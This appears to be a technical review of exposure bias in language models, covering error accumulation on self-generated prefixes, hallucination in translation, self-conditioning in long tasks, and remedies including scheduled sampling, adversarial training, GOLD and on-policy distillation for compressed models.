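| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 13.44 | 1.37 |
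| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.88 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | none | – | 0.310 | 9.42 | 1.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 5 | 0.248 | 10.48 | 1.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 5 | 0.046 | 71.76 | 0.30 |

Detoxification can also harm particular groups without lowering average fluency. Wang and colleagues warn that it could censor marginalised voices, and the tools these methods use make that a realistic concern. GLOSS chooses directions using a list that includes slurs, which some groups have reclaimed. Singh and colleagues measure perplexity on Wikipedia articles, where a model could do well even if it had become much worse at writing African American English. Testing for this would require harmless text by and about the affected groups, and people from those groups to judge whether the model still handles it well.

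## Whether errors accumulate as a model reads its own output

The strongest claim about exposure bias is that errors accumulate, because each poor token makes the prefix less familiar to the model and another poor token more likely. A longer text is more likely to contain a mistake even at a constant error rate, so the claim holds only if earlier errors raise the rate of later ones.

### A bound from imitation learning

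Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, trace the worry about accumulating errors to a 1989 paper on a self-driving vehicle. Imitation learning trains a program to act as an expert does. If the program learns only from good driving, it sees few examples of how to get back into the lane, so it may not know what to do once it drifts.

Arora and colleagues treat text generation as imitation learning. The prefix is the situation, the next token is the action, and the human writer is the expert. Teacher forcing corresponds to behavior cloning, in which a model learns from recordings of the expert without trying out its own actions.

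Let ε be the model's average error per token on human prefixes and *T* the length of the text. The regret is the model's total error on its own prefixes, minus the expert's. It lies between two limits:

$$T\varepsilon\le\text{regret}\le T^2\varepsilon$$

The lower limit describes a model that does as well on its own prefixes as on human ones. For the upper limit, suppose that every token after the first mistake is also wrong. The chance that the first mistake comes at position *t* is at most $\varepsilon_t$, the error rate there, and it can spoil at most *T* tokens. Adding up the positions gives

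$$\text{regret}\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,T=T\times T\varepsilon=T^2\varepsilon$$

With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.01, the regret is between 1 and 100. The upper limit is useless here, since a text of 100 tokens cannot contain more than 100 wrong ones. An exact calculation for the same example shows how much depends on recovery:

| After a mistake | Expected wrong tokens out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The next token is as reliable as before | 1 |
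| The model has a 50% chance of recovering at each token | 1.9 |
| The model never recovers | 37 |

The upper limit assumes that the penalty for a wrong token is at most 1. The lower limit assumes that a model does no better on its own text than on human text, which is usually plausible but not guaranteed. Both require an expert who can say what should follow any prefix, including one that no person would write. For example, it is hard to say how "She opened the river" should continue.

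### When the quadratic growth disappears

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that error need not grow as *T*². It analysed the log loss, which language models minimise in training, and considered whole texts instead of the average error per token.

Suppose the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation. The model and the expert then produce identical text until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is writing, so a model that rarely disagrees with the expert on the expert's texts will also rarely disagree on its own. If the chance of any disagreement over 100 tokens is 5%, the regret is at most 0.05 × 100 = 5.

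The resulting bound, which holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, is

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of example texts, |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from, and *R* is the largest total penalty a text can receive. If each token can add a penalty of up to 1, *R* equals the text's length *T*, so the regret grows in proportion to *T* rather than *T*².

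This result depends on two main conditions. First, the model must reuse the same weights at every position, as transformers do. Otherwise |Π| grows with the length, and the quadratic growth can return. Second, one of the candidate models must match the expert exactly, which is doubtful when the expert is everyone who has written for the web. Foster and colleagues show that when no candidate matches, the effect of length depends on how one measures the mismatch.

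Human writers also don't always continue a text in the same way. If the expert chooses at random, the number of example texts needed for a given regret can grow with *T*², even with only two candidate models. It grows in proportion to *T* if no single choice changes the expected outcome by more than a fixed amount. Quadratic growth can also occur when the model generates text and the expert corrects it, so training on a model's own text does not avoid the problem in general.

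The experiments gave mixed results. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, the gap between the learner and its expert hardly changed as the task grew from 50 to 500 steps. The gap did widen with length in the one text task, where a small GPT-2 had to close three kinds of brackets in the right order, for example by completing "([{" with "}])". Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer tasks needing a more complex model, and a rough measure of the network's complexity did rise. Teacher forcing therefore need not make the gap grow quadratically, but the theory does not show what happens with real text.

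### Excess errors in GPT-2

Arora and colleagues measured the growth directly. They gave the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, 20,000 openings of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and let it continue up to a total of 512. A second GPT-2, with further training on Wikipedia, stood in for the expert. They compared the two models' probabilities at each token and calculated the excess error:

$$\frac{\text{regret}-T\varepsilon}{T\varepsilon}\times 100\%$$

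This is zero if errors do not accumulate. The table also shows seq-rep-4, the share of repeated four-grams:

| Decoding | Excess error | seq-rep-4 | Distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, *k* = 5 | 70% | 0.809 | 10,966 |
| Greedy | 61% | 0.899 | 7,833 |
| Nucleus sampling, 0.94 | 49% | 0.222 | 22,582 |
| Temperature 1 | 39% | 0.188 | 23,729 |
| Top-*k* sampling, *k* = 100 | 35% | 0.169 | 26,251 |
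| Temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.156 | 25,225 |
| Human text | – | 0.027 | 28,739 |

Arora and colleagues describe the growth of the total error as nearly quadratic, but the error is far below the upper limit of *T*²ε. An excess of 61% means that the total error was 1.6 times what it would have been without accumulation. At the upper limit, the excess would be 9,900% after 100 tokens.

The experiment also supports their warning about perplexity. Log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on human prefixes, but only 0.40 with the average error on the model's own prefixes.

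Decoding rules with a lower excess error generally produced less repetition. But Arora and colleagues varied only the decoding rule, not the trained model, so their results do not separate cause from effect. Accumulated errors might cause loops, or greedy decoding might cause them for other reasons, and the two models might then disagree about how the looping text should continue.

The result for temperature 1.2 also fits poorly with the original claim. This setting picks unlikely tokens more often, which should make the prefix stranger, yet it had the lowest excess error. Arora and colleagues conjecture that some randomness keeps the model away from prefixes that lead to repetition. If so, picking the most likely tokens does more harm than picking unlikely ones.

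The stand-in for the expert is another weakness. It also learned by teacher forcing, so its predictions after a strange prefix may be no better than those of the model under test. Only the stand-in had extra training on Wikipedia, so part of the growing gap could come from the model under test drifting out of Wikipedia's style, which is not an error in the ordinary sense.

*Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) compared training methods instead, on a task where models write questions. People rated the outputs from 1 to 4. Ratings for the maximum likelihood model dropped considerably for longer outputs, while those for a model trained with GOLD stayed fairly stable. With human-written prefixes, accuracy hardly changed with length, so long questions were not simply harder to predict. However, the models determined the length of their own outputs, so some questions may have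 been long because the model had already made an error.

### Human prefixes and model prefixes

If a model's own prefixes do harm, replacing them with human ones should help. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested this with a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia. They took a human-written opening of 20 tokens and extended it with a prefix that came either from the original article or from the model. The model then wrote 20 more tokens, and they calculated

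$$\frac{\text{score after a human prefix}}{\text{score after a model prefix}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the source of the prefix made no difference. If errors accumulate, the ratio should rise as the prefix gets longer.

One of the scores was BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a text shares with human-written references. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, the version of the study published in 2021, reports a BLEU ratio of 0.998 for prefixes of 20 tokens and 1.003 for prefixes of 100. The only sign of growth was in a measure of diversity, whose ratio rose from 1.002 to 1.010.

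BLEU does not measure whether a continuation fits its prefix, so the team also ran a test in which they knew the true probabilities. They used a large model's output in place of human text, trained a smaller model on it, and measured how far apart the two models' next-token distributions were. The distance was at most 3% greater on the smaller model's own prefixes than on the large model's, and it did not grow with length.

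Human ratings mostly agreed with these results. After 60-token prefixes, raters gave the continuations an average quality score of 3.61 out of 5 when a person had written the prefix and 3.59 when the model had. The average scores for how well the continuation fitted the prefix were 3.93 and 3.80, and this gap was about the same with 20-token prefixes.

To check whether their test was sensitive enough to detect harm, He and colleagues shuffled the words of the human prefixes. The BLEU ratio rose to between 1.06 and 1.10, and the distance between the models' predictions nearly doubled, so the measures can detect a bad prefix. When they let the model generate more text after the shuffled words before scoring it, the damage shrank. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it keeps errors from accumulating.

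They also argue that teacher forcing is less biased than its critics suppose. Its loss measures the probability the model assigns to whole human texts, and plain sampling produces each text with exactly the probability the model assigns it. Training therefore brings the distribution of sampled texts closer to that of human texts, even though the model is never trained on its own output.

How strong this guarantee is depends on the error per token. If ε is the average log ratio between the true and the predicted probabilities, then *T*ε is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human and model texts. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the probability of any event can differ between the two by at most

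$$\sqrt{T\varepsilon/2}$$

With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.0001, a loop could be at most 7 percentage points more common in sampled text than in human text. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 71 points, which rules out very little. Neither limit applies to greedy decoding, because it does not sample from the model's probabilities.

He and colleagues construct a toy model that would fail their test. Half of its training texts begin with A, but it begins 90% of its own texts with A and predicts badly only after that letter, which gives a ratio of 1.8. They think maximum likelihood training is unlikely to produce such a model, because a model should mostly write what was common in its training data and should predict well after it. This argument is reasonable for sampling, but not when greedy decoding gets stuck in a loop, because the model then keeps repeating sentences in a way that was very rare in its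 training data.

A model can also have a good ratio and still write badly. A model that ignored its prefix completely would score a perfect 1 but produce nonsense. ScratchGAN, which was trained without teacher forcing, mostly had ratios below 1, so it predicted better after its own text than after human text. It still wrote worse than models trained by maximum likelihood.

### Why the results differ

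The choice of decoding rule explains part of the disagreement. Arora and colleagues found the most accumulation under greedy decoding and beam search. He and colleagues mainly used plain (ancestral) sampling, because rules that cut off unlikely tokens improve the model's prefixes and could hide exposure bias. But their comparison did not include greedy prefixes, which are the most repetitive.

Decoding cannot be the whole explanation, because Arora and colleagues still found an excess error of 39% with plain sampling. The two studies also used different measures. A few tokens that the model badly underrates can dominate the log ratio that Arora and colleagues used but barely affect total variation, one of the distances in the other study. Suppose the expert gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the model gives it 0.001. The token adds 0.1 × log(0.1/0.001), or 0.46, to the log ratio. If the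 model gives it 0.00001 instead, that contribution doubles to 0.92, while the contribution to total variation only rises from 0.099 to 0.09999.

Arora's experiment also used longer texts, of up to 512 tokens, and a model that had not been trained specifically on Wikipedia. Neither team applied the other's measure to its own texts, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes. The results are compatible if a model recovers well from sampled text on a familiar subject and badly from greedy text.

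### Mistakes before a loop

Chiang and Chen investigated whether exposure bias causes GPT-2's repetitive loops. They reasoned that if it does, the model must make mistakes before a loop begins, and those mistakes must put the network into a state that did not occur in training.

To test for mistakes, they compared 50 greedy continuations, cut off where the loop began, with the human originals. They identified the model's version 78% of the time, against 50% by chance. This is weak evidence of mistakes, since greedy text is often bland enough to recognise even if each token is acceptable.

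To test for unfamiliar states, they counted how many hidden states from real text lay within a fixed distance of each hidden state in the generated text. Under greedy decoding, the number of neighbours dropped quickly as the text went on, and about 93% of the outputs looped. With sampling, the number stayed close to the level for real text, and fewer than 1% looped. The loops probably cause much of the drop because they are unlike real text, so the counts from before a loop starts are more informative.

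About ten tokens before the repetition began, the number of neighbours did fall below the level for real text. It then kept falling in the comparison with text that GPT-2 had not seen in training, but in the comparison with its training text it rose sharply before falling again. Chiang and Chen suggest that the network was processing its own poor text as if it were familiar. That is possible, but it makes the idea hard to test, because a mistake could then move the network either away from familiar states or towards them.

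They conclude that exposure bias is likely to be part of the cause, with self-reinforcement then keeping the loop going. They did not test whether correcting the early mistakes made the loops disappear. Lee's experiment came closer by replacing two tokens, but these were the first tokens of the loop itself.

### Translations unrelated to their source

Machine translation provides better evidence, because the source sentence makes it easier to tell when a model has gone wrong. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German–English models on medical text and tested them on other subjects, such as law, film subtitles and the Koran. They counted hallucinations, which they define as translations that are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. A verse that tells the reader not to listen to those who deny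 the truth became "Do not drive or use machines", a typical warning from a medicine leaflet.

Hallucinations accounted for 1% to 2% of translations of medical text and 33% to 35% of those on unfamiliar subjects. Wang and Sennrich then continued training with minimum risk training, in which the model writes several translations and learns to favour the better ones. This reduced hallucinations on the unfamiliar subjects from 35% to 29% for one model and from 33% to 26% for another. BLEU scores on medical text hardly changed.

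They also examined how a hallucination could continue once it had started. For sources on unfamiliar subjects, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in the correct translation with those it gave to the tokens in a random medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation had clearly higher probabilities only for the first few tokens. After that, the probabilities were about the same, so the model was relying more on the English words so far than on the German source. If a translation started badly, the source therefore did little to correct it. Minimum risk training widened the gap between the two sentences' probabilities at later tokens.

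This also explains why a more thorough search can make translations worse. An unrelated sentence scores poorly only at the start, so a wide beam may keep it long enough to overtake the correct translation. As the beam grew from 1 to 50, hallucinations rose from 27% to 39% in the better baseline model and from 24% to 32% after minimum risk training.

Wang and Sennrich changed the training and kept the decoding the same, so their evidence for a causal link is stronger than Arora's. But minimum risk training also rewards similarity to the reference translation, so the improvement may not come entirely from practice on the model's own text. Most of the hallucinations remained. He and colleagues tested a model trained on Wikipedia with Wikipedia text and found little harm, which fits the contrast between subject areas.

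### Earlier mistakes in newer models

Much larger models can still do worse after reading mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns. Each model had a dictionary that assigned numbers to 100 words. On each turn, it received one word and had to add that word's number to the total. If the first two words are "river" (12) and "chair" (−7), the correct totals are 12 and then 5.

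They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous answer, even if that answer was wrong. A mistake that the model merely carried forward therefore did not count again. If the accuracy per turn were a constant *p*, the chance of completing *t* turns without a mistake would be $p^t$, which falls to one half after

$$t=\frac{\log 0.5}{\log p}$$

turns, or about 69 turns for an accuracy of 99%. When Qwen3 32B answered without reasoning first, it was almost perfect on the first turn but had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. The accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on.

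The longer context alone might explain the fall in accuracy. To separate the effect of length from the effect of errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history increased, an effect they call self-conditioning.

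Even models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, made more mistakes as the share of errors in the history rose, although they were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors.

Self-conditioning does not necessarily require unfamiliar prefixes. Suppose 95% of people who do such sums make mistakes 1% of the time and the other 5% make them 30% of the time. Before seeing any answers, one should expect an error rate of about 2.5%. After two mistakes in ten answers, the odds that the person is one of the careless ones are

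$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{0.3^2\times0.7^8}{0.01^2\times0.99^8}\approx 2.96$$

or a probability of about 75%, and the expected error rate rises to 23%. A model that predicts human text accurately should therefore expect more mistakes after mistakes, just as it should expect more abuse after an insult. Sinha and colleagues also suggest that the effect comes from predicting the likeliest continuation. This would help explain why scale does not remove it, since larger models are better at picking up patterns in their context.

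By contrast, when the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results rather than likely continuations. Another is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. In their reasoning, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

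Step-by-step reasoning alone does not seem to be enough, because ordinary models still got worse when prompted to reason. Hiding older turns helped Gemma 3 12B, which supports the second explanation, but this works only when the task does not depend on those turns. When asked to check their previous answers, Gemma 3 models improved at first but ran out of context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

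Reasoning also let models complete far more steps within one turn. Without it, even the largest models tested could not reliably add more than six numbers. GPT-5, since superseded, used reasoning to add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. If its errors were independent and it never corrected them, that would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

The running total is an artificial task, so the team also read records of failed attempts by AI agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They estimated that 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating earlier mistakes. They caution that judging whether a step in these tasks is correct is often subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it does not know what else to try.

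The Qwen3 result applies to mistakes in earlier answers. The model can ignore those answers and work them out again. Within a single chain of thought, a reasoning model still has to continue from its own mistakes. OpenThinker3 1.5B failed in this way when it repeated an error in a counting problem.

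## Training methods that let a model learn from its own output

The obvious remedy for exposure bias is to include the model's own tokens in the training prefix. If unfamiliar prefixes make a model's regret grow faster than the length of its text, training on them should slow that growth. But it is hard to decide what the model should learn to write next, because the training text has no continuation for a model-generated prefix such as "She opened the river". Methods differ widely in how they supply this target and in their drawbacks.

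### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, mixed the model's own output into the prefix during training. At each position, the training program adds the true token, as in teacher forcing, with probability ε. Otherwise it adds a token that the model has just predicted. The target is still the next token of the training text.

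An untrained model would fill the prefix with random tokens, so ε starts near 1 and falls as training goes on. It can fall in a straight line, exponentially or along an S-shaped curve. On the S-shaped curve, its value at update *i* is

$$\varepsilon_i=\frac{k}{k+e^{i/k}}$$

With *k* at 1,000, ε is 0.999 at the start, 0.87 after 5,000 updates, 0.5 after about 6,900 and 0.04 after 10,000.

The team tested this on image captions, using a recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time. The scores are for BLEU-4, the version of BLEU that uses sequences of up to four words:

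| Tokens in the prefix | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| Always the true ones | 28.8 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 |
| The same schedule, with random tokens instead of the model's | 29.2 |
| Always the model's | 11.2 |

Random tokens account for 0.4 of the 1.8 points gained, so part of the benefit came from noise in general. Training with the method took about as long as before. A system that used it won a captioning competition in 2015.

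Replacing a word in the prefix with the model's own choice while keeping the original next-word target can teach the repetition that the method is meant to reduce. Suppose the training sentence is "She opened the old window", and the model picks "window" where the text has "old". The prefix is now "She opened the window", but the next target is still "window", so this step trains the model to write "window window".

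Scheduled sampling also creates a practical problem for transformers, which normally score every position of a passage at once. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that scheduled sampling prevents this, because each token the model picks depends on the mixture of true and predicted tokens before it. The common solution is to run the model twice. In the first pass, the model reads the true text and predicts a token at every position. Some of these predictions then replace true tokens, and the second pass computes the loss on the mixture. According to *Mixed Cross Entropy Loss for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), the first pass needs no gradients, and two passes are still faster than generating the text token by token.

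The shortcut makes training less realistic because each substituted token is the model's response to a human-written prefix. Consecutive substitutions may therefore not fit together, and the model gets no training on how one of its mistakes leads to the next. Later variants mostly changed the schedule. *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) makes the chance of a substitution depend on the token's position in the sentence. DySI, which Lin, Jwalapuram and Joty tested on repetition, oversensitivity and toxicity, also belongs to this family.

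### A model that learns to ignore its prefix

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that the mismatched targets harm the model even with unlimited data. Suppose the training data consists of two texts, "A B" and "C D", which occur equally often. A perfect model starts with A half the time and C half the time, then always writes B after A and D after C.

Now let the program replace the first token with a sample from the model. The sample is A or C with equal probability, whichever text it came from. When the model sees a substituted A, the target is B half the time and D half the time, so the token tells it nothing. When the program keeps the true A, the target is always B. Averaging the two cases, the lowest loss goes to a model whose probability of B after A is

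$$\varepsilon+\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}=\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}$$

| ε | Probability of B after A | Share of output that is "A D" or "C B" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% |

At ε = 0, the best model under this loss learns which tokens are common at each position and ignores the preceding tokens. It would recover from any mistake because earlier tokens would not affect later ones, but half of what it wrote would be wrong.

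Huszár speculates that scheduled sampling still won a captioning competition because training stopped well before it reached this optimum. The task may also have helped, since a captioning model that relies less on the previous words can still use the picture, while a model that continues a story has only the prefix. The score of 11.2 for a model trained entirely on its own tokens fits Huszár's analysis, although Bengio's team thought the task was too hard to learn that way.

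Huszár also questioned whether exposure bias was the right diagnosis. Maximum likelihood minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from human text *P* to the model *Q*:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Maximum likelihood training penalises a model heavily for missing something people write, but only lightly for writing things that nobody would. Someone reading the model's output cares more about the second fault, which is measured by KL(*Q* ‖ *P*), where *Q* is the model's distribution and *P* is the distribution of human text. Computing this requires the probability that a person would have written the model's text, which is unknown. Huszár suggested adversarial training as a workable approximation.

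### Discriminators and rewards

In adversarial training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish human text from the model's, and the model learns to produce text that the discriminator classifies as human. Together, the two networks are called a generative adversarial network (GAN). The model always continues its own prefix and is trained on the discriminator's output instead of a target. One obstacle is that text consists of discrete tokens, so a tiny change to the model's weights usually leaves the chosen token the same. The training program therefore cannot directly compute which changes would make the discriminator more likely to classify the text as human.

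*Professor Forcing* (2016) avoids this obstacle. It trains a discriminator to classify, from the network's internal activity, whether the network is processing training text or its own output. Alongside its ordinary training, the network learns to behave the same way in both cases. Unlike scheduled sampling, this method requires training a second network.

Text GANs completely removed the gap between training and use, so they were a good test of how much exposure bias matters. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia and Larochelle (2018) noticed that many GAN papers measured sample quality but ignored variety. A model that always writes the same good sentence would score well by that standard. Lowering the temperature of an ordinary model also trades variety for quality, so they compared the methods across a range of temperatures. Models trained by maximum likelihood gave consistently better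 combinations of quality and variety than the GANs did. Caccia and Larochelle concluded that exposure bias seemed to be less of a problem than the difficulties of GAN training.

*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) introduced ScratchGAN, which came closer to matching maximum likelihood. It did slightly better than maximum likelihood on a measure of overall consistency but worse on local consistency. Another measure suggested that its samples were less varied. None of this shows that exposure bias is harmless, because a GAN might remove the harm but lose more through unstable training than it gained.

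A reward can also replace the discriminator. Ranzato and colleagues let the model write a whole text, then scored it against a human reference, for instance with BLEU. The REINFORCE algorithm raises the probability of every token in a text that scores above average and lowers it for tokens in a text that scores below average. If a translation scores 0.3 and the average is 0.2, every token in it gets the same weight in the update, including any wrong ones. An untrained model writes nothing worth rewarding, so their method, MIXER, begins with ordinary training, then applies the reward to the last few tokens of each text and gradually extends it towards the beginning.

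The gains from such rewards were often small. In *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, Pang and He trained their question-writing model further with BLEU as the reward, which raised its BLEU score only from 14.23 to 14.55.

### GOLD and longer outputs

Pang and He's own method, GOLD, reached 16.10. It uses the mathematics of reinforcement learning but learns only from human-written examples. Ordinary training gives every token of an example equal weight. GOLD changes the update to

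$$\sum_t p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;\hat Q_t\;\nabla\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The first factor is the model's current probability for the true token, with a minimum so that no token is ignored entirely. The second, in the best version, is the sum of the probabilities that an ordinary model gives to this token and the next few. If the second factor is the same, a token with a probability of 0.8 counts four times as much as one with 0.2. Training therefore mostly improves the model's predictions of tokens to which it already gives a moderate probability, and does little for unlikely ones.

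Training with GOLD made the model worse by one measure, raising its perplexity on human-written questions from 29 to 158. But the model no longer depended much on careful decoding. With sampling from the 20 likeliest tokens, the ordinary model's BLEU score was 10.08 and GOLD's was 15.38. GOLD also scored higher under greedy decoding, by 16.06 to 14.13, so it does more than reproduce the effect of a low temperature. With BART, a stronger pretrained model, people preferred GOLD's questions 38.0% of the time and the ordinary model's 28.5%, with the rest tied.

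GOLD trains only on human-written prefixes. The full derivation requires weights that account for the entire prefix, but these proved unstable, so Pang and He kept only the weight for the current token. Their derivation therefore does not support their claim that GOLD's ratings are steadier on long questions because it trains on prefixes from the model's own distribution. The longer questions must have improved for another reason, perhaps because a more cautious model makes fewer early mistakes to recover from.

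### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation, the form in common use now, gets its targets from a teacher model. Ordinary distillation compares the student with the teacher on a fixed text *y*:

$$L_{\text{fixed}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}\sum_t \text{KL}\bigl(p_T(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\bigr)$$

On-policy distillation makes the comparison on a text ŷ that the student has written:

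$$L_{\text{own}}=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p_S}\sum_t \text{KL}\bigl(p_S(\cdot\mid \hat y_{<t})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid \hat y_{<t})\bigr)$$

The teacher model predicts the next word from the same prefix as the student, which fixes the main fault of scheduled sampling. After "She opened the window", the teacher might assign a high probability to "and", whereas scheduled sampling could train the student to produce a second "window". Using a teacher also makes Huszár's preferred divergence computable, because a teacher model's probabilities are known, unlike a human writer's.

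The direction of the divergence matters, as an invented example shows. Neither student matches the teacher:

| | Teacher | Broad student | Narrow student |
|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| window | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| river | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| KL(teacher ‖ student) | – | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| KL(student ‖ teacher) | – | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Ordinary distillation favours the broad student, which writes "river" 30% of the time, while the reversed divergence favours the narrow one, which avoids "river" but writes "door" almost every time. Reversing the divergence could therefore change how much nonsense a student writes and how varied its text is, even if the prefixes stayed the same.

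On-policy distillation is closely related to reinforcement learning. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, write both as the same update, in which each token's probability moves up or down according to a number called its advantage. In reinforcement learning, the advantage comes from a reward for the whole answer. In distillation, it is

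$$A_t=\log p_T(\hat y_t\mid\hat y_{<t})-\log p_S(\hat y_t\mid\hat y_{<t})$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, the advantage is −2.3. If the student gives it 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +0.7. Reinforcement learning would push up every step of a correct answer equally, including a bad one, while distillation can push down the bad step and leave the others.

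| Method | Who wrote the prefix | What the model learns from | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on fixed text | A person or the teacher | The teacher's probabilities at each token | Scoring texts with the teacher |
| Reinforcement learning | The student | One reward per answer | Writing texts |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's probabilities at each token | Writing texts and scoring them |

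For one 7-billion-parameter student model, writing and scoring the output took up 76% of each training step. Developers still include this kind of stage in training, and Yu and colleagues cite recent releases from Xiaomi and NVIDIA as examples.

The benefit varies a great deal between methods. Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DistillLens*, compared ways of training a GPT-2 model with 120 million parameters to imitate one with 1.5 billion. The scores measure overlap with reference answers, averaged over five sets of instructions:

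| Method | Text used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | Fixed | 17.20 |
| Reversed divergence | Fixed | 17.56 |
| GKD | Student's own | 17.51 |
| DistiLLM | Student's own | 17.88 |
| MiniLLM | Student's own | 21.32 |
| DistillLens | Fixed | 21.12 |
| DistillLens and MiniLLM | Both | 21.86 |

GKD, which trains the student on text it generates, did no better than training on fixed text with the divergence reversed. DistillLens trains the student's intermediate layers to resemble the teacher's, and it nearly matched the best on-policy method without using any text from the student. At least for this small model, learning from its own text was neither sufficient nor necessary for a large improvement.

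### Repairing heavily compressed models

The most striking recent gains are in models damaged by quantisation, which stores a network's weights in fewer bits. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced four small models from 16 bits per weight to an average of 2.79 or 1.88. Simple rounding left the three Qwen3 models unable to solve any of the mathematics or coding problems. Distillation on fixed text restored 88% of the original performance on short questions, where the test only compares the probabilities of listed answers, but 35% on MATH-500, where the model has to write a solution. On-policy distillation then raised the MATH-500 figure to 70%.

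The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B at 2.79 bits, shows what had gone wrong. The first two columns cover 200 MATH-500 problems with greedy decoding:

| Version | Ended in repetition | Hit the length limit | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 12% | 27% | 27.2% |
| Compressed, distilled on fixed text | 70% | 95% | 10.4% |
| Then distilled on its own text | 17% | 53% | 24.2% |

Chen and colleagues explain this as exposure bias made worse by compression. Rounding errors slightly change each prediction, so the compressed model's output soon diverges from the text it trained on, and longer answers give this more chances to happen. Compression did reduce performance more on tasks with longer answers. But those tasks are also harder, and compression might reduce performance more on harder tasks regardless of answer length.

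In a controlled comparison, the team gave the older method the same number of additional training steps as on-policy distillation, on the same problems, using answers the teacher had written. For Qwen3 1.7B at 2.79 bits, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 20.6% to 23.2%, while on-policy distillation raised it to 45.6%. On-policy distillation did better in all 16 such comparisons. In mathematics, giving the older method two or three times as many steps hardly helped.

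Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the prefixes. The on-policy stage also rewarded correct answers and reversed the divergence, and either change could account for some of the gain. The loop figures compare the model before and after the new stage, so they include the effect of extra mathematics training. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the teacher was also a larger model, Qwen3 1.7B, instead of an uncompressed copy of the student.

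The on-policy stage for Qwen3 4B at 1.88 bits took only 260 steps and 57 GPU-hours, compared with 6,400 steps and 820 GPU-hours for the distillation before it. Each on-policy step took about 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as a distillation step, even though it covered only 32 or 64 texts instead of 768. The method used little compute here because the model needed so few steps. It could not have replaced the distillation, since a teacher can't give useful feedback on output that is all gibberish.

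### When the teacher reads the student's text

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, but the teacher then has to score tokens that follow prefixes it would never have written. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call this reversed exposure bias. With Qwen3-32B or gpt-oss-120b as the teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, they found that the teacher consistently gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did. They argue that the training signal therefore mostly penalises the student's tokens and provides little positive guidance.

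That pattern would appear even with a perfect teacher. The advantage, averaged over the student's own tokens, equals the negative of the divergence between the two models, so it is negative whenever they differ. The measurement therefore shows that the student and teacher disagree, but not whether the teacher's feedback gets worse.

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has more direct evidence. In its experiment, a 4-billion-parameter teacher finished solutions that a 0.6-billion-parameter student had started. The longer the student's part, the less often the teacher reached the right answer, until it did little better than the student. Some of those openings may have been impossible to recover from, so this still does not prove that the teacher was confused. Pipis and colleagues also reported a teacher that escaped its student's loop every time.

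Another experiment in the same paper trained students on only part of each text. Using the first 30% of the tokens worked about as well as using all of them, while using the last 30% taught the student almost nothing. These results fit better with the idea that the student learns to avoid early mistakes than with the idea that the method works mainly by teaching it to recover late in a text, after errors have piled up.

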